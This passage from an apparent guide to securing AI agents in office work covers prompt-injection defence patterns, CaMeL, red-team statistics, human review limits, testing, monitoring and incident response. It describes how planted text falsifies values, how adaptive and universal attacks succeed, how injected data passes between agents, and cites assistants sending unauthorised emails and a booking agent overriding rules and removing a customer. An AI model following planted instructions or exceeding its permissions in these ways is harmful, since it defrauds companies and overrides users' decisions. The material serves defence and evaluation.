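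**Plan-then-execute** makes the agent commit to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If an employee asks the agent to send her manager today's schedule, the plan is to read the calendar and email the manager. A calendar entry planted by an attacker cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email. The agent cannot change the plan when it finds something unexpected, so the pattern is better for regular reports and record updates than for diagnosing faults. It is also harder to use for tickets because the ticket is itself the request, and a plan based on an attacker's text could include the attacker's steps. The plan should instead come from the technician or the ticket's category.

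**Code-then-execute** replaces the list with a program that can contain conditions and call isolated models to read documents. It gives similar protection and allows more complicated records work, such as reconciling data from several systems. The program is harder to write than a list because it must cover every case before it reads any data.

The **map-reduce** pattern gives each document to a separate model with no tools. Each model returns an answer in a restricted form, such as a number or "yes", and ordinary code or another model combines the answers. This pattern suits invoices, CVs and suppliers' offers. A supplier can misrepresent its own offer in its file, but it cannot make the system leave out a rival's lower price, because no model reads both files. The company loses any information that does not fit this form, such as an unusual delivery condition.

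Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this pattern with an agent that finds invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Each file goes to its own model, which determines whether the file is an invoice, and another model writes the email. The model that writes the email must not receive the files' text or names, because a supplier can choose both.

In the **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers, shows the planning model only labels for them, and inserts the real values when a tool runs. An attacker who plants text can still falsify a value but cannot choose an action. Some tasks are difficult because the planning model can't see the material. The pattern suits email and document work that needs answers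 in free text.

It is also the only one of the six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply to a coding agent. An isolated model converts outside documentation into a list of functions in a strict format, for instance with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that list. This leaves little room for planted instructions, but the agent loses the explanations and examples in the documentation. An agent that has to understand a bug report cannot work this way, so coding agents depend more on sandboxes and restricted accounts.

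### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a price list to the email address on a supplier's latest invoice:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that fetches the invoice, extracts the address and sends the price list.
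2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the invoice to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model never sees the result.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the invoice.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the company's policy. This might allow price lists to go only to addresses in the supplier database. If planted text has replaced the address, the interpreter refuses to send the email.

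The separation in the first three steps prevents the invoice from adding actions to the program. The policies deal with false values inside an action the employee did request. Companies have to write and maintain these policies for every tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to become difficult in organisations with hundreds of tools. CaMeL also trusts the employee's request, so it would not have stopped the AgentForger attack, in which a link supplied the request.

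According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks with comparable task performance in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Later tests confirm the security result but show a larger drop in usefulness.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The researchers used five models and left the data policies off. Across 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. One of the researchers had helped create CaMeL.

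Most of the failures arose because CaMeL commits to a program before it sees any data. In some tasks, it became clear only after a tool returned its result that another action was needed. An ordinary agent could then add a step, but CaMeL can only follow its program. Several times, one agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, which the program then used. The design can introduce this kind of error without any attack, so a company that uses CaMeL for records should check that the data match the request.

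Developers of competing systems report a larger drop in completed tasks with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that with MiniMax-M2.7, the user's task also failed in many of the cases where CaMeL stopped the attack. Competitors have less reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but the results also depend on whether the model can reliably write the programs CaMeL needs. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% for the original study, though their reference for it leads to a different paper. A buyer should test CaMeL with its own tasks and model, and count how often the user's task succeeds and the attack fails.

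Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Text planted in the database could therefore make the messaging agent send confidential data to an outsider.

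Their solution gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and makes the interpreter keep them apart. With this change, no attack succeeded in the tests, and task success fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Untrusted data can still determine which of the actions already in the program is taken. For example, if a program pays invoices below €1,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a clerk, the amount on the invoice determines whether a clerk sees it.

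### Instructions, training and filters

Adding a warning to the prompt is much easier than redesigning an agent, and warnings can help when nobody is attacking. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave assistants emails that contained one permitted request and one that required an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the models were told that external messages needed approval, these rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

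*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that adapted to its earlier failures as it tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions. Warnings in the prompt, markers around the user's text and an input filter all failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks. Ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with other defences.

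This supports putting the final check outside the model, but the check was easier in this task because the program knew exactly which text to look for. A company can do the same for a known password, but not for every false amount a supplier might invent. The chatbot also had no tools. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The weaker defences were still useful in combination. Without the output check, they let 23 of 5,000 attacks extract something, but no secrets.

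Training has made models more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The model family and training method affected these rates more than general ability did. Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation, which outsiders usually cannot, so the rates may be too high for many office systems. But someone who emails a support queue can often try hundreds of times with little effort, and at a success rate of 0.5%, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

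Training a model to resist prompt injection can also work better on some types of task than on others. Meta SecAlign, which was trained this way, let only 1.9% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo. On the less predictable tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks succeeded more than four times as often, and the model completed 53.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Filters have particular trouble with emails that contain no suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the filters were given only the email, with no information about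 what the user had permitted.

When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails with a false claim, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from. The original model also replied to 49.8% of the emails without such a claim, so both models often went beyond the user's request. These results are a good reason not to give a summarising assistant a tool for sending email, though they do not make training useless.

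### The argument that agents may always fall for prompt injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no improvement in models or filters can solve the problem completely. For example, an email telling the invoice agent that a supplier has a new bank account could come from the supplier or from a criminal. If the agent sees exactly the same information in both cases, it cannot treat them differently.

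Let p be the probability that the agent changes the account. If the email is false, the agent makes a wrong change with probability p, and if the email is genuine, it fails to make a legitimate change with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. This is also true of a more capable model, because the information needed to tell a false email from a genuine one is missing.

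The proof is correct, but it applies only if the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this condition and accept that trustworthy verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, an employee who calls the supplier on a number already on file gets information that is not in the email. The title's "always" is therefore plausible for an agent that must act on any claim without outside checks, but much less plausible for one limited to a short list of actions that a company can verify.

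The two errors also differ in cost. If a false bank change could lose €50,000 and a phone call costs €20, the company should set p to zero and let staff make the genuine changes. In the proof's terms, the agent then fails on every legitimate request, but the company has only lost automation for one uncommon task.

Their experiments show why the agent should not make such decisions by itself. An automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker could see the assistant's instructions and revise each email up to 15 times. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best emails also worked on three other models in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases. But the assistant always had a tool that could send email to anyone, and its instructions told it to act without asking when that seemed appropriate. The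 experiments did not test an assistant without that tool or a design such as CaMeL.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation can make an agent ignore legitimate information. If a travel refund request says that the department head has approved it, an agent that ignores all claims in emails will ignore the approval even when it is genuine. This is a problem where approvals exist only in emails. If a company records them in its expense system, ordinary code can look them up there, so the agent doesn't need to trust the email.

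### Redesigning the invoice agent

The company can now divide the invoice agent's work so that no model both reads a supplier's file and changes a record:

1. A program gives each file to an isolated model in a new session. The model has no tools and sees no other documents.
2. The model fills in five fixed fields. The program rejects any value in the wrong form and sends the file to a clerk.
3. Ordinary code finds the purchase order and compares the invoice with the agreed price and the warehouse's record of what arrived. It creates an entry if they match and otherwise asks a clerk to look.
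4. Payment goes to the account already in the supplier's record. Neither the model nor the matching program can change that record.
5. If the file shows a different bank account, the program holds the payment and opens a case. An employee contacts the supplier using details already on file, and any change goes through a separate system with its own approval.

This is a form of the map-reduce pattern in which ordinary code combines the results. The table shows what the code can check and what an attacker can still do:

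| Field | Accepted form | Comparison | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters and digits | Earlier invoices from the supplier | A second bill under a new number, if the order is still open |
| Order number | Ten digits | Open purchase orders | A different open order from the same supplier |
| Invoice date | A calendar date | Delivery date and payment terms | A slightly earlier date that brings payment forward |
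| Total | A number with two decimals | Agreed price and goods received | An overcharge small enough to pass |
| Bank account | A valid account number | The supplier's record | No change of account, but a false mismatch can delay payment |

The design leaves out free-text fields such as "description" and "notes", because another agent might later read them. If employees need the supplier's comments, they can open the original file.

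Suppose the company ordered 400 filters at €12.50 each, or €5,000 in total. It accepts invoices that differ from the order total by up to 2%, to allow for delivery charges and rounding. A hidden instruction in the file makes the model record €5,095 instead of the €5,000 shown on the page. The code accepts this value because it is a valid number, the order exists and the difference is 1.9%. If the same thing happened on 500 invoices a year, the company would lose €47,500.

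CaMeL would not reliably prevent this kind of attack either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that gave an agent false data without changing its intended actions, and 23.1% of them succeeded even with CaMeL's data policies on. Checks on the agent's outputs were ineffective because the actions were the expected ones.

The company could reduce the loss by paying the agreed price and sending every invoice that differs to a clerk. If 15% of its 10,000 monthly invoices differ for legitimate reasons, the clerk would have to check those 1,500 every month. A cheaper option is to add up each supplier's small differences over the year and investigate when the total passes a limit. Neither method works for services such as consulting, which may have no fixed price or delivery record, so those invoices should go to the employee who ordered the work.

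The redesign still removes the most serious risk. If a criminal sends a false invoice in a supplier's name, the payment now goes to the real supplier. A dishonest supplier can still overcharge, but the company knows who received the money and can try to recover it.

A supplier's phone number and email address need the same protection as its bank account details. If an agent can update contact details from an email, an attacker can first replace the phone number and later ask to change the bank account. An employee who calls to check the change would then be speaking to the attacker.

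## Reviewing, testing and monitoring the system

Even after the redesign, the invoice agent can record a wrong amount, and a clerk still decides what to do with every invoice that doesn't match. The company needs to find out how often mistakes get through, notice when that rate changes, and be able to undo the damage. Many companies rely mainly on human review for this, although reviewers can miss much of what they are supposed to catch.

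### How well people check a model's work

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a clerk accepting the wrong cost code. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as an invoice the agent skipped. Errors of omission are particularly hard to catch in office work because nothing on the clerk's screen shows that something was missed.

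The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen that accepts a change with one click but requires a written reason to reject it may therefore lead reviewers to approve more wrong changes.

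Experts also follow bad advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised studies of doctors. In one, systematically biased AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed well alone. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports a January 2026 finding by Wharton researchers that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

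This evidence suggests how to design the check, though it doesn't show what share of wrong invoices a clerk would miss. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task, but can increase it otherwise. A clerk could therefore type in the total from the PDF before the software shows the model's figure. This would be too slow for 10,000 invoices a month, but it is practical for large payments.

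### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

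Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Assuming the same starting point for volume and review, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

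The quality measures changed little, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

How often developers reverse changes is much weaker evidence about security, because they reverse a change when they notice that something is broken, and code with a security flaw usually works. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its productivity gain may be larger than most companies can expect.

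Reviewers at this company did not neglect AI-written code more than other code. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in a larger set of projects. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Comments per line fell for human-written code too. The main problem therefore seems to be reviewers' workload, which labelling AI-written code would not reduce.

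*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. When others do review AI-generated code, it may take them more work. One study summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

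### What review can catch and which actions deserve it

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if the evidence is available. An approval screen should show the old value, the proposed value, the relevant passage in the source document and who wrote it. Ordinary software should build this screen from the tool command itself, because planted text may also have shaped the agent's description of the command. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists this risk and notes that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions.

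Even a good review screen will not reveal that the agent failed to create a record, or that a claim matching the source document is false. Programs that count records and compare totals are better at finding missing records. Only an outside check, such as a phone call to the supplier, can expose the false claim.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that having a person oversee a machine can give a false sense of security. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. In an office, a clerk should not be able to override a correct arithmetic check just because the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

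The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Actions should need a person's approval if a mistake would have serious consequences, as with system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

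Reviewers' time limits how many of the agent's actions can require approval. A clerk who spends two minutes on each request for six hours a day can review 180. If the agent produces 900 requests a day, the company needs five clerks or has to require approval for fewer actions. One clerk could get through all 900 by spending 24 seconds on each, but the reviews would lose most of their value.

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the items they review and using software to stop those errors from taking effect. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The earlier invoice example assumed a catch rate of 80%, and at 60% twice as many errors would get through.

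### Acceptance tests for ordinary errors

Before launch, the company can run the agent on a random sample of past items and count the mistakes. Suppose it finds none in 300. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. When a sample contains no mistakes, dividing three by the number of items approximates this bound.

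| Items checked | Errors found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

With 10,000 invoices a month, an upper bound of 1% on the error rate still allows up to 100 wrong records a month. The task's criticality rating should determine whether that is acceptable.

Requiring a perfect result on 300 items would reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing. If the company checks 2,000 items and allows up to 12 errors, the upper bound on the error rate is the same, but this agent has about a 79% chance of passing. The larger test costs more, so it makes most sense for a system that will run for years.

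The calculation assumes a random sample and correct reference answers. A vendor's demonstration files are not a random sample of the company's invoices. The people who prepare the reference answers should work from the original documents without seeing the agent's output, or automation bias will make the agent look better than it is.

A good average can also hide failures in a rare but important category. If 1% of tickets report security problems, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. An agent that misfiled a third of security reports would still have about a 30% chance of filing all three correctly. The company should draw a separate sample from each category in which a mistake could do serious harm.

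### Tests over long sequences

In Laban and colleagues' tests of repeated editing, rare large failures caused most of the damage. When an agent edits the same document many times, the whole sequence should therefore count as one test. If a company tests 15 documents with 20 edits each and sees no large failure, it has tested 300 edits but only 15 sequences, so the upper bound on the failure rate per sequence is about 18%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 sequences without a large failure, or 6,000 edits, which is feasible if a program compares the documents.

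Testing alone will still miss some damaging failures. Suppose one sequence in 500 deletes 2,000 customer records. A test of 300 sequences has a 55% chance of missing this failure, even though it deletes an average of four records per sequence.

The company therefore also needs checks during normal use. After every run, a program can compare the result with the source records. Besides checking the number of entries and the totals, as in the ledger example, it can look for missing identification numbers and confirm that fields outside the task have not changed. If something doesn't match, the program should keep the previous version and hold the new one for a person to review. The agent must not be able to edit the source records, or an early mistake could end up in the data used to check later results.

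### Tests against attackers

A 1% error rate is more dangerous when someone is trying to cause the error, because they can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the ticket form is public, an attacker can write a script that submits that many tickets overnight.

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this would take almost 6,000 test attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

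*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition where expert attackers made 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making 21 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The rate is an average across many models and scenarios, so it does not predict how any one help desk would perform.

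Real attempts are also not independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes tests of five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or emailing a user's files to a stranger. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The average combined tasks that usually succeeded with others that rarely did, so a company should report a separate success rate for each harmful action.

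Attackers can also improve their methods, so testing a system only against a fixed list of old attacks can greatly understate the risk. On one set of office tasks, the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in developing the attacks. These figures are weak evidence about current models.

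A short test can miss weaknesses. When Deep and colleagues attacked a chatbot's defences, they saw long periods with almost no leaks before a sudden breakthrough. Two of the defences lasted about 250 rounds of ten attacks each before they failed, so a tester who stopped after 100 rounds would have rated them far too highly.

NIST later helped analyse the competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A company can therefore test its system with attacks developed against the most resistant models available.

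Limits enforced by ordinary code are much easier to test than limits that depend on the model following instructions. A tester can log in with an invoice agent's account and try to change a supplier's bank details. If the database blocks the change, the tester doesn't have to try thousands of differently worded prompts. The tester still has to check every other route to the same data and repeat the test whenever someone changes the permissions.

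### Monitoring for rare attacks

A detector that works well in a test can be almost useless in a queue where attacks are rare. Suppose a help desk receives a million tickets, 10 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, and staff will probably stop reading carefully long before they reach a real one.

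Catching all 10 attacks rather than 99% of them would hardly change this. But if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of ordinary tickets, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 would be real.

A company can also monitor what the agent tries to do. Suppose only 2,000 of the million tickets lead the agent to request a sensitive action, and these include all 10 malicious ones. Running the same detector on just those 2,000 tickets would raise about 20 false alarms and 10 real ones. Monitoring sensitive actions would miss attacks that use only permitted, ordinary-looking actions, such as setting a security report's priority to low. The company can look for them by reviewing a random sample of finished tickets each week.

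Some alarms work without a statistical detector. The database can raise an alarm whenever the agent's account requests something it is not allowed to do. The security team can also create a fake customer record that no real task would require, and investigate any attempt to open it.

Monitoring should cover ordinary errors as well as attacks. A sudden rise in rejected approvals, corrections or tickets in one category may mean that a supplier has changed its template or a vendor has updated the model. Either change can make the launch tests out of date.

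### What to log

Investigators can trace and reverse an agent's changes only if the company has kept the following for each run:

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full input, including standing instructions and retrieved text | Finding what the model had read |
| The source and writer of each piece of text | Finding other records with text from the same person |
| The model version and settings | Finding other runs that may have the same fault |
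| Every tool command, its result and the account it used | Establishing what the agent did and with whose permissions |
| The previous value and the new value of every changed field | Restoring the record |
| Who approved the action and what the screen showed them | Finding out why the review failed |

Rerunning the agent on the same input does not replace the log, because a model can produce a different answer each time. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the log. The six agencies also recommend requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted.

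Companies need to keep logs for at least as long as the errors they help to repair remain uncorrected. In the earlier example, staff corrected 5% of the remaining errors each month, so 54% of the original errors would remain after one year and 29% after two. If the company deleted its logs after 12 months, more than half of the errors from the start of that period would still be uncorrected, and staff could no longer trace them.

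Complete logs also create a risk, because they collect customers' messages, and sometimes passwords, in one place. The company can remove passwords before storing the logs and limit who may read the rest. If it has to delete personal data after a certain time, it can keep the list of changed fields for longer than the full text.

For undoing a change, the most important part of a log is the previous values. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. If a log had recorded the customer's place on the list, the gym's staff could have restored it.

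Restoring an old value can also overwrite newer work. If the agent changed a supplier's address in March and an employee corrected it in May, restoring the February value would replace the correction with an outdated address. Rollback software should automatically restore only the fields that still contain the agent's value, and send the others to a person.

### What to do after an incident

The company should decide on the order of steps in advance and practise them:

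1. Stop the agent, its scheduled runs and any other agents it can call. Suspend its account but do not delete it.
2. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the affected records before anyone cleans them up.
3. Replace every password and token the agent could reach, then test that the old ones no longer work, a step that Cline missed.
4. Search for other runs that read the same text or used the same model version. Use the dependency trace to find everyone who relied on the results.
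5. Warn those people so that they can stop payments, decisions or software releases based on wrong records.
6. Remove the planted text, if there is any, and restore the changed fields.
7. Establish whether the cause was an attack, a model error or an ordinary software flaw, and fix it.
8. Repeat the attack and the acceptance tests, then restart with fewer permissions than before.

Legal deadlines for reporting a breach may begin when the company discovers it, so someone should deal with them at the start of the response. Rolling back the system's changes cannot retrieve sent emails or stolen data, so the company also has to warn the people affected.

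*Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, calls for kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state. A company can test both by stopping the agent on an ordinary day and reversing the previous day's changes on a copy of the database.

### What official guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is guidance from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published it on 1 May. The most restrictive advice in the guidance is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages.

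This advice is hard to reconcile with the document's opening, which states that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Taken literally, the advice would rule out many uses in this field that companies and governments have already adopted. It is still a sensible starting point while tests and standards are immature, provided that the organisation judges risk by tracing how an agent's output is later used.

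The Australian Signals Directorate's later advice is consistent with the joint guidance. On 24 July, it recommended minimal permissions, approval for high-impact actions, logging and regular testing against attacks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). After the gym incident, it also advised individuals to keep agents away from sensitive tasks and to review what the agents do (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

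OWASP, a non-profit software security project, publishes a list of ten risks: hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. The list doesn't set operating rules, but a deployer can use it as a checklist by naming the control for each risk. It is less helpful with ordinary data-entry mistakes, which need the acceptance tests described above.

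NIST's work is most useful for measurement. It has released an extended version of the AgentDojo tests that companies can run themselves. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST also launched a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the programme covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, with guidance to follow.

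The six agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and check one another's outputs. However, a second agent that reads the same planted text may make the same mistake as the first. The competition that NIST helped to analyse produced "universal" attacks that worked across different models and scenarios. An independent check, such as one against a separate database, is safer.

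The joint guidance doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so each organisation has to choose its own. The invoice company might accept a 1% error rate for cost codes, which it can correct later, but refuse to let the agent change bank accounts at all.

### When to launch, restrict or withdraw a system

A company can start by letting the agent only suggest actions, then let it create drafts, and finally let it complete a few reversible actions by itself. Before each of these stages, it should meet the following conditions:

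- Someone has traced the uses of the agent's output and is responsible for keeping the trace up to date.
- The company could tolerate the worst action the agent's permissions allow.
- The upper bound on the error rate is below the chosen limit, both overall and in each serious category.
- The agent has passed tests as long as its real sequences of work, and a program checks every run against the source records.
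- Testers have tried each forbidden action with the agent's own account, and attacked the agent with methods adapted to it.
- Staff have enough time for the expected approvals and alarms, and have practised stopping the agent and restoring records.

If any of these conditions no longer holds, the company should go back to letting the agent only make suggestions. It should do the same after a bad result in the regular samples, or when there is a new model version, a new tool or a new use of the output, until someone has repeated the relevant tests. If the limit is 1% and the agent's error rate is at that limit, a sample of 300 should contain about three errors, and seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time.

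Withdrawing the agent is the right choice if it could cause unacceptable harm that no check outside the model can prevent, or if staff cannot trace or reverse its changes. Withdrawal may also make sense if checking the agent's work takes too long. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 invoices a month would take a clerk about 333 hours, and an agent that needs this much checking may save no work.
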